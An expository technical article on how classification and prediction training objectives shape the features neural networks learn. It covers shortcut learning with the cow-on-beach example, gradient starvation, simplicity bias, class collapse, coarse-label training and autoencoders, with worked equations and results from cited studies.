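# How Prediction and Classification Objectives Shape a Model's Concepts and Their Robustness

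## What classification and prediction ask a model to learn

Researchers train neural networks on two broad kinds of task, classification and prediction. In classification, the network assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph. In prediction, it infers all or part of the input itself, such as the next word of a text, a hidden patch of a picture, or a whole picture given a description of its subject. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) traces the comparison of the two approaches to a 1975 analysis of two statistical classifiers. The two tasks reward a network for learning different features of the data, and those features affect how it behaves on data unlike its training set.

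Given a photograph of a cow standing on grass, a network trained with a *classification objective*, also called discriminative training, outputs a probability for every possible label. The loss, the number that training reduces, depends only on the probability of "cow", so the network can use any feature that raises this probability, whether the animal's outline or the green at the bottom of the frame. Under a *prediction objective*, the loss depends on how well the network reproduces all or part of the photograph. If part of it is missing, the network must fill in hide, in the right light and at the right angle, where the cow's flank was, and grass where the meadow was. This loss rewards information about both the cow and the grass, but it gives the network no information about which one the label "cow" refers to.

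*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) made the cow a stock example by running photographs through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels described water and shore but no animal, and for another by the sea, the tagger gave "mammal" but not "cow". To measure this kind of failure, Beery and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. The network misclassified 19.06% of animal pictures from camera locations in its training set and 41.04% from new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Scenery therefore explains only part of the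 problem, and lighting and camera angle also change with location.

### Probabilities and losses

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label. Four probabilities recur in this subject. $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the input. $p(x)$ is the probability of the input whatever its label, $p(x\mid y)$ the probability of the input given a label, and $p(x,y)$ the probability of the pair. The pair factors in two ways:

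$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Dividing by $p(x)$ gives Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y').$$

Suppose the photograph shows a cow on sand and the candidate labels are "cow" and "camel". Both $p(x\mid \text{cow})$ and $p(x\mid \text{camel})$ are small, because few cow pictures contain sand and few camel pictures contain a cow's head. The choice depends only on how the two labels compare, since the denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for both. A *generative classifier* chooses the label with the largest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$.

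Taking logarithms of the first factorisation shows what a label loss leaves out:

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(x).$$

Discriminative training minimises the first term on the right and ignores the second. *Discriminative and Generative Transformer-based Models For Situation Entity Classification* (2021) compares the two objectives for documents. The discriminative classifier maximises $\log p(y\mid x)$ summed over the data, and the generative one maximises $\log p(x,y)$. Kasa and colleagues interpret the sum of the two terms as two related tasks that share one network, where sharing can help if the network is large but forces a trade-off if it is small.

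For a network with parameters $\theta$, the label loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{label}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction adds up a loss at every position $t$, each conditioned on the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

By the chain rule of probability this sum equals $-\log p_\theta(x)$ for the whole text, so it leaves no token out. Masked prediction hides a set $M$ of positions and scores only those, using the visible tokens on both sides:

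$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{j\in M}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{\text{visible}}).$$

Kasa and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens at a time. The image version usually replaces the logarithm with the squared error between the original pixels and the network's reconstruction.

Latent prediction moves the target from the input to a summary of it. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, write the loss as

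$$L_{\text{latent}}=\big\lVert g_\phi(f_\theta(c))-\mathrm{sg}(f_{\bar\theta}(t))\big\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the visible part of the input and $t$ the hidden part. One encoder, $f_\theta$, summarises the visible part, and a predictor, $g_\phi$, guesses from it the summary that a second encoder, $f_{\bar\theta}$, makes of the hidden part. The "stop-gradient" operation $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the loss from adjusting the second encoder directly; typically that encoder follows a slow average of the first. Designers need some such device because both encoders could otherwise output the same constant for every picture and bring the loss to zero. Unlike the next-token loss, this one is no likelihood of the input. If the second encoder drops the position of each blade of grass, the loss ignores it too. Dutta and colleagues count this as an advantage and argue that reconstructing pixels pulls learning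 towards low-level detail.

### Next-token prediction is also classification

The contrast between "classification" and "prediction" is ambiguous because next-token prediction is formally a kind of classification. At each position, a language model chooses among a fixed list of tokens, and it is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes next-token prediction as classification over the entire vocabulary.

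Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, locates one real difference in the data. An image in a standard training set has one label. A stretch of text can recur many times with different continuations: after "She is excellent at her role as a", the next word may be "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". For a given context with observed next-token frequencies $\hat p$ and model probabilities $q$, the average loss is

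$$H(\hat p)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\Vert\,q).$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the continuations are, and no model can reduce it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies. When every input has exactly one label, the entropy is zero, and a classifier can push its training loss towards zero with any rule that fits the labels. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats language modelling as classification with "soft" labels, which spread probability over a few permissible tokens.

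The more important difference here between classification and prediction is how much of the input the target describes. A photograph's label is a single target that omits nearly everything in the photograph. In next-token training, each token is a target in turn, so the targets together make up the text. The loss formula alone is not enough to tell which kind of training is under way. If engineers append "The label is positive" to a film review and compute the loss only on the last word, they are in effect training the model to classify, even though the objective has the form of next-token prediction.

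A text can carry far more information than a class label. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the standard link between loss and information: if a model gives an outcome probability $p$, the loss $-\log_2 p$ is the number of bits needed to record that outcome with a code built from the model's probabilities. A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, on average, and reaches that maximum when all values are equally likely. A text of 1,000 tokens carries about 3,000 bits, assuming 3 bits per token.

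The assumption is somewhat low for fiction. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) per token for the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that poetry takes more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and that the number for web pages keeps falling as the preceding context grows to about 10,000 characters. These differences don't change the order of magnitude. *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an estimate by the computer scientist Yann LeCun with a larger gap, of 10 to 10,000 bits per labelled example against millions when the input supplies the targets.

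These counts measure the information in the target, not what a network learns from it. An author's arbitrary choice between two synonyms adds bits, and so does sensor noise in a photograph. Donoway and colleagues show the difference with random labels. They add up the bits needed to encode each label as training proceeds, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. Random labels take many bits to encode, but the result is near zero because nothing in them carries over to new data. Conversely, a single well-placed example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the labels. The 300-fold gap shows that a prediction objective covers far more of the input, but not whether the additional bits concern cows.

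### Getting a label out

How a model is trained and how someone extracts a label from it are separate choices. For example, a language model trained to predict the next token can classify film reviews in two ways. The first method places the review first and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The second places each label before the review, adds up the log-probabilities of all the review's tokens, and picks the label that makes the review most probable, after weighting by how common each label is. The first method needs one pass through the network, while the second needs one for each label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built text classifiers of the second kind by replacing the usual start-of-text marker with a special token for each class.

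The first readout computes $p(y\mid x)$ and the second $p(x\mid y)$. If the model's probabilities formed one exact joint distribution, the two would be consistent under Bayes' rule. Trained networks only approximate such a distribution, so the two readouts can be inconsistent. Kasa and colleagues compared both arrangements on nine text-classification datasets. Putting the label first generally worked better with few training examples, and putting it last worked better with many. They trained a separate model for each arrangement, so the comparison mixes the effect of the readout with the effect of the training format.

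### Encoded and used

When a photograph passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A *concept representation* is a pattern of activations that carries information about a property people can name, such as the presence of grass. Researchers usually test for one with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier fitted to predict the property from the frozen network's activations on many photographs. If the probe succeeds on photographs not used to fit it, the network *encodes* the property. If it fails, the activations may lack information about the property, or may hold it in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

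A probe can succeed even if the network's decisions don't depend on the property. The network *uses* a feature if changing the feature changes the output. To test whether it uses grass to recognize a cow, one can replace the grass behind the cow with sand and see whether the label changes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates a similar edit for use in training. Software separates the object from its background, fills the hole left behind, and recombines objects and backgrounds at random.

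A classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach may still encode the features needed to recognise it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the internal features of a standard ImageNet-trained network fixed and retrained only its final linear layer. The network then relied less on backgrounds, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The features needed to recognise the objects must already have been there, but the original final layer had given too much weight to the backgrounds.

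### Measuring what survives a shift

The shape of a cow is a *core feature*, meaning that it goes with the label in both training and deployment. Grass is a *spurious feature*, because it goes with the label in the training photographs but may not elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. Stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons were in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all fit the training set. They would also have passed a test on new images of the same kind, so no amount of such testing could have shown which rule the network had learned. Moving the objects revealed that it had learned location.

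*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. In *subpopulation shift*, the same combinations of label and spurious feature appear in different proportions. Li and colleagues use the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people are men. In *domain shift*, the data come from a new source. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another, which may collect and stain its samples differently.

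Average accuracy can conceal a failure on a rare combination, so researchers often report *worst-group accuracy*. With $a$ for the spurious feature,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{(y,a)}\ \text{accuracy on examples with label } y \text{ and feature } a.$$

In experiments by Li and colleagues, a conventionally trained classifier reached 92.4% accuracy on ordinary CelebA test data but only 50.5% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy is harder to measure in practice because someone must first identify and annotate the spurious feature. Measuring accuracy under domain shift requires no such annotation. On Camelyon17, the same kind of classifier fell from 95.2% to 78.3% at the new hospital.

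A model may do better under shift simply because it is a better model all round. *Effective robustness*, a measure that Li and colleagues take from work by Taori and others in 2020, corrects for this:

$$\text{effective robustness}=A_{\text{shift}}-\beta(A_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $A_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy on data like the training set, $A_{\text{shift}}$ is accuracy on the shifted data, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to comparable models that predicts $A_{\text{shift}}$ from $A_{\text{in}}$. Suppose models with 90% ordinary accuracy typically score 70% under shift, and models with 95% typically score 76%. A new model that scores 90% on ordinary data and 76% under shift has six points of effective robustness, while one that scores 95% and 76% has none, although both are equally accurate on the shifted data.

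### Shift, attack and search

"Robust" also covers situations that have little in common. In a natural shift, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the model. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make the model err, often by a change too small for a person to notice. In sustained optimisation against a score, a search process keeps changing its output to raise the score a network gives it, and the output may end up far from any real example. Developers create this situation when they train a language model to raise the scores its answers get from a second network, called a reward model. *Overoptimisation* begins when the score keeps rising but quality stops improving.

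Success in one of these settings does not carry over to another. A network could withstand every tiny change to an image's pixels and still mistake a cow on sand for a camel, because replacing a meadow with a beach changes a large part of the picture. Another network could classify the cow by faint patterns in its coat rather than by the meadow, but an attacker can alter those patterns without visible effect. Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which adversarial robustness did not translate into robustness under distribution shift.

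Generative and label-trained classifiers rank differently under random damage than under natural shift. Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts than label-trained ones. But when Kasa and colleagues deleted words at random, their large next-token classifier lost a tenth of its performance once 37.8% of the tokens were gone, while a label-trained network of similar size lost that much only at 51.1%. Neither test involves a search for inputs with high scores. Accuracy on real photographs, including those from new places, limits how wrong a "cow" score can be on photographs, but an optimiser that can produce any array of pixels can also search for errors on inputs that don't resemble photographs.

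## How a classification loss chooses among features

At each step of training, gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves every weight a little to lower the loss. Whether a cow classifier comes to rely on the animal's outline or on the grass depends largely on how much these steps change the weights that detect each feature. The size of these changes varies during training, and learning one feature early can shrink the updates the network needs to learn another.

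### The gradient from one example

Take two labels, $y=+1$ for "cow" and $y=-1$ for "camel", and a network that outputs one score $f(x)$, positive for "cow". The network gives the correct label the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y f(x)}}.$$

With this formula, the label loss $-\log p$ becomes the logistic loss, and its derivative with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial f}=-y\,(1-p).$$

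By the chain rule, the gradient on any weight is, in size, the weight's effect on the score times $1-p$, the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. For the same effect on the score, an example with $p=0.5$ therefore produces a gradient fifty times as large as one with $p=0.99$. With more than two labels, the gradient on the correct label's score still has size $1-p$.

Now suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, $f=w_c c+w_s s$, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $c$, the outline, always equals $y$. The spurious feature $s$, the ground, equals $y$ with probability $r$, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Averaged over the data, one step changes the two weights in proportion to

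$$\Delta w_c\propto \mathbb E[\,1-p\,],\qquad \Delta w_s\propto \mathbb E[\,y s\,(1-p)\,].$$

Training starts with both weights at zero, so $p=0.5$ for every picture. The average gradient is then 0.5 for the core weight and $r-0.5$ for the spurious weight, which is 0.4 at $r=0.9$. When the two signals are equally strong, the core weight is therefore larger from the first step.

A stronger signal can reverse the order. Suppose the ground covers so much of the picture that it reaches the network as $\pm3$. Its weight then receives three times the gradient, and each unit of that weight moves the score three times as far, so the ground's contribution to the score initially grows at a rate of $9\times0.4=3.6$, compared with 0.5 for the outline.

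In the extreme case, the classifier has learned the ground alone and is calibrated: when it gives a label the probability $r$, that label is correct with frequency $r$. A cow on grass then has $p=r$ and pulls on the core weight with $1-r$. A cow on sand has $p=1-r$ and pulls with $r$. Typical pictures make up a share $r$ of the data and exceptions the rest, so the average gradient on the core weight is

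$$r(1-r)+(1-r)\,r=2r(1-r).$$

It has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18 at $r=0.9$, and to about 0.02 at $r=0.99$. The gradient on the spurious weight is zero at this point, so that weight does not change until the core weight has grown.

The two halves of the sum are equal, so the exceptions supply half of the gradient however rare they are. At $r=0.99$, one picture in a hundred contributes as much gradient as the other ninety-nine together. If a large network memorises the exceptions, half of the remaining gradient on the outline disappears, even though the network has learned nothing more about cows.

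Exceptions also affect where training ends. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier result about linear networks. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training converges to the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, this classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With the ground at $\pm3$ and some exceptions in the data, the weights must satisfy both $w_c+3w_s\ge1$ and $w_c-3w_s\ge1$. The smallest such weights are $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$, so the trained classifier uses only the outline.

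If the training data has no exceptions, the only condition is $w_c+3w_s\ge1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are 0.1 for the outline and 0.3 for the ground. The ground then supplies nine tenths of the score, so a cow on sand scores $0.1-0.9=-0.8$ and is classified as a camel. A few exceptions are enough to make a linear classifier rely on the outline eventually, but the gradient is so small that this may take far longer than anyone trains.

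### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this kind of effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. They approximate a very wide network by a linear function of its weights and split what it can learn into separate directions, which they call features. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

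$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

that is, if strengthening $i$ leaves the network less responsive to $j$, although $j$ itself has not changed. For two weakly coupled features, they prove that the stronger starves the weaker under cross-entropy loss with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

They also showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The network trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Neither longer training, weight decay nor a different optimiser restored the curved boundary.

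Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut, shows how this can reduce accuracy under distribution shift. The task is to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, shape can predict at most 75% of them. A conventionally trained network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, while one trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test data. Colour was the better predictor during training, so favouring it reduced the loss, but the network relied on it so heavily that shape could not outweigh it at test time.

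Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores, which keeps $p$ from approaching 1 because of one feature alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The new network had still learned the colours. On coloured images without any digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the conventional network, but it was much less confident, so shape could determine the prediction when a digit was present. On the CelebA hair-colour task, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. These gains required some tuning. The CelebA variant has four adjustable settings, and on Coloured MNIST all the methods had access to the test environment when their settings were chosen.

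### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation explains how a feature learned early hinders the learning of others, but not which feature is learned early. Shah and colleagues proposed that it is the simplest one, and measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs. The boundary needs one piece if all positive values of a coordinate have one label and all negative values have the other, and four if the labels alternate over five stretches of the coordinate.

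Their synthetic data had 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 complex, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates a network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which destroys its relation to the label. Shuffling all the complex coordinates at once had no effect on the network's ranking of the examples, while shuffling the simple one reduced the ranking to chance. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and one network used only the simple coordinate even when there were 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the complex ones perfectly, so a lack of capacity does not explain the result.

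Four standard image networks behaved the same way on pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. The networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict better. In another test, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate correct for only 95% of examples and left the complex ones perfect. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, which is higher than the simple coordinate alone allows, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples. Fitting the exceptions this way would have removed the part of the gradient that favoured the complex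 coordinates.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses the hinge loss, whose gradient is exactly zero once an example is far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary. The weights on the complex coordinate barely move from their random starting values.

These results seem to contradict maximum-margin theory, since a classifier that combined all 50 coordinates would have a much wider margin than one that used a single coordinate. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that for deep networks the theory concerns the margin between hidden activations. A network can have a wide margin there but a narrow one between inputs, so small changes to an input can change the predicted label.

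It is less certain how far the extreme form of the bias extends to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues call the extension a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias under it, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

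### What an untrained network already encodes

The number of straight pieces is a property of the data, but Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for the source of the preference in the untrained network. They built images with controlled properties. In the Navon set, small copies of one letter form the outline of a different, larger letter, so the large letter is the shape and the small ones are the texture. The Trifeature set combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one property while the others varied independently, and fitted linear probes for every property before and after training.

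Even with random weights, AlexNet encoded several properties of its input images. In Trifeature images, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. In Navon images, probes on the same layer identified both letters with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. Training made the target property easier to read, unless probes could already read it perfectly, and made the other properties harder to read. It suppressed those other properties only partially. For example, a network trained to name shapes still encoded some colour, but less than before training.

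When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Probes could also read colour most easily from the untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted every label. When shape determined the label and colour was only correlated with shape, training suppressed colour by about the same amount for most strengths of the correlation, and strengthened it slightly only when the two matched 90% of the time.

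Hermann and Lampinen also tested an easy feature against a more reliable one that was harder to extract. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained the easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained the hard feature, which required a nonlinear computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easy feature when the easy feature matched only 80% of the time.

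Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only where the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet network, by contrast, encoded the object features well enough for a new final layer to use them. A classification loss can therefore leave a core feature encoded but unused, or prevent the network from encoding it in a usable form.

### Predictivity and availability

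In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) combined these findings into an account with two quantities. *Predictivity* is how often a feature alone gives the correct label, like $r$ in the calculation above. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature. They varied availability by amplifying a feature's signal, as with the ground at $\pm3$, or by passing the signal through layers of a random network so that it took more computation to recover.

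Some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically justified, since a correlated feature carries real information. The study therefore compares each network with the optimal classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Reliance measures how much more closely the network's decisions follow the shortcut than the core feature. A bias of zero means the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics warrant.

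The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout. When a shortcut was equally predictive but had a stronger signal, networks relied on it more than on the core feature. They relied too much on a shortcut with a signal 64 times as strong, even when its predictivity was only 0.85. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in those with linear units. Hermann and colleagues then encoded the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, and varied each feature's availability by changing the size of its shape. When one shape was four times as large as the other, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may be one reason classifiers so often use them.

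In their theoretical analysis, Hermann and colleagues find shortcut bias in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but not in linear networks. This fits the cow and camel calculation, where strengthening the ground signal changed the speed of learning but not the final linear classifier, as long as the data included some exceptions. They describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their proof covers very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

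The two quantities are also harder to separate in practice than in the synthetic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a feature's availability from a network's learning behaviour and found that it rose with the feature's correlation with the true label. On Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another shortcut.

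### What happens inside a class

All the features discussed so far help to predict the label. A Highland cow's long coat distinguishes it from a Jersey, but if both are labelled "cow", representing that difference does not lower the loss. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme outcome, which they called *neural collapse*, where a trained classifier's representations of examples within each class converge.

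To see why the label loss favours this arrangement, suppose training could place the last hidden activations of every example freely, with a penalty on their squared length. For a fixed final layer, the label loss is a convex function of those activations. Replacing all the activations in a class with their average therefore cannot raise the average loss for that class, and it lowers the penalty unless the activations were already identical.

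If every training cow produced the same activations, no probe could tell the breeds apart on those pictures, though one might still do so on new pictures. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed this possibility in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* for a related objective, the supervised contrastive loss. This loss has no classifier. It pulls together the representations of examples with the same label and pushes other representations apart. In their model, each input is the sum of a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise.

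Every solution that minimises this loss gives all the training examples in a class the same representation. But Xue and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, some of these solutions preserve the subclass on new examples, so a linear classifier can predict it almost perfectly. This is possible because the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples. The network can respond to fluffiness and cancel the response on each training example by also responding to that example's noise. A new dog has different noise, so the cancellation fails and the dog's fluffiness shows in the representation. This cancellation requires large weights. The solution with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution, does not respond to fluffiness, so no linear classifier can recover the subclass from its representations. This outcome on new data is called *class collapse*.

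Whether the model's representations keep the subclass feature therefore depends on gradient descent as well as the loss, and the effect of gradient descent changes during training. Xue and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the subclass feature, a linear network learns it early. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, using only its 20 broad labels, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the 100 finer labels from its representations. Accuracy on the finer labels rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), to around 80% for some subclasses, and then fell, while accuracy on the broad labels never fell. The later fall is an experimental result, not a proven one, and they tentatively attribute it to a bias of gradient descent towards simple solutions.

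Training without labels has problems too. An unsupervised contrastive loss pulls together altered copies of the same picture and pushes different pictures apart, so it rewards any feature that distinguishes pictures, even a useless one. When Xue and colleagues added one random bit to each CIFAR-100 image as an extra channel, a narrow network trained this way reached 23.5% accuracy on the broad labels, while a much wider one, with room for more features, reached 57.4%. Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses helped with the failures of each. On unmodified CIFAR-100, accuracy on the finer labels was 26.1% with the supervised loss alone and 41.4% with the combination.

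These results are only suggestive for ordinary classifiers, because cross-entropy is a different loss. Xue and colleagues do cite experiments in which more neural collapse on the training data could go with less on the test data. A measurement on training examples is therefore a poor guide to what the network encodes about new ones.

### Eight labels against a thousand

Class collapse suggests that coarser labels should produce poorer concepts, since more distinctions then fall inside a class. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) found that whether this happens depends on what "poorer" means. They trained networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs, using 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000, and kept everything else the same within each architecture.

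Mehta and Bonner derived the coarse labels from other networks that had already been trained, such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. They took a network's representation of each photograph, found the direction along which these representations varied most, and split the photographs at the median into two classes. Splitting along each further direction doubled the number of classes, so three directions gave eight. CLIP's first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Each of the eight CLIP-derived classes contained between 94,073 and 221,129 photographs.

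The study compared the new networks with people and monkeys using *representational similarity analysis*. This method measures how differently a network responds to each pair of images, and does the same for brain responses or human judgments. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. The brain data were recordings from two macaques and scans of eight people viewing natural scenes. The human judgments came from 12,340 participants, who picked the odd one out of three objects in 4.7 million trials covering 1,854 kinds of object.

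Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in alignment with higher visual areas in both species. The eight-class network aligned clearly better with human judgments, scoring higher for 82% of the object kinds. It also scored above every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself, although the study did not test those differences for statistical significance. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs aligned better with human judgments than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The general pattern held for three newer architectures, with one training run per condition.

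The choice of distinctions mattered at least as much as their number. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness, had lower brain alignment than an untrained network. A network trained on eight hand-defined classes, based on whether things were natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, matched the 1,000-class network on human brain data and exceeded it on human judgments, though it did worse on the judgments than networks trained on the CLIP-derived classes. With classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, alignment increased with the number of classes, passing the 1,000-class network on human judgments from 10 classes upwards but on brain data only at 57. An eight-class label from CLIP carries at most three bits, but CLIP's much richer training determined which distinctions those bits recorded.

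These results are compatible with class collapse. The comparison with human judgments covers objects as varied as gorillas, engines and asparagus, so a network can score well by cleanly separating animals, food and vehicles, even if it no longer distinguishes one breed of cow from another. Mehta and Bonner say that fine-grained recognition must require more than a handful of broad classes. The method of comparison can also hide detail. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature looked almost the same, by representational similarity, as one trained on the easy feature alone. The alignment scores also do not show whether a network relies on shortcuts. A classifier that separates animals from vehicles as humans do could still use the grass to recognise a cow.

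## How a prediction loss chooses among features

A classification loss can favour grass because grass predicts the label. A loss that scores how well a network reproduces a photograph can favour grass too, even though it uses no label. Grass often fills more of the picture than the cow does and varies a great deal between pictures, so getting the grass wrong adds a lot to the pixel error.

### One number of storage

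An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. Suppose each photograph consists of two independent numbers with mean zero: $b$ for the background, with variance 9, and $o$ for the object, with variance 1. Suppose also that the code can hold only one number.

If the network stores $b$, it reproduces the background exactly, and the best it can do for the object is output the mean, which leaves an average squared error of 1. If it stores $o$, the error is 9. Any mixture of the two leaves an error greater than 1; for example, the sum $b+o$ leaves 1.8. The best autoencoder therefore stores only the background.

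Suppose we want to tell cows from camels, and only $o$ differs between them. A classifier that reads the code can only guess, even though the autoencoder has solved its own task perfectly. More photographs would not help, because they would not change the two variances. In the earlier cow and camel calculation, a few cows on sand eventually turned a linear classifier towards the outline, because each one raised the label loss. The autoencoder has no label loss, so a cow on sand is just another picture with an unusual value of $b$.

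The preference depends on the features' scale and on how many numbers the code can hold. Multiplying $o$ by 4 raises its variance to 16, and the code then stores the object instead of the background. At the original scale, a code with room for two numbers can hold both and reduce the error to zero, but gradient descent still tends to learn the background first because the background accounts for nine tenths of the initial error.

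### Features that reconstruct and features that classify

The example is a small case of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. A linear autoencoder arrives at the same solution. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) examined how much those directions relate to what is in a picture. They split the pixel variation of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, into high-variance and low-variance directions, and trained a classifier on images that contained only one part. Test accuracy was 45% with the top directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explained only 20%.

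Backgrounds account for much of this mismatch. For images of objects without a background, a linear code with a fifth as many values as the image was enough to do both reconstruction and classification well. The mismatch grew with backgrounds, higher resolution, and more classes.

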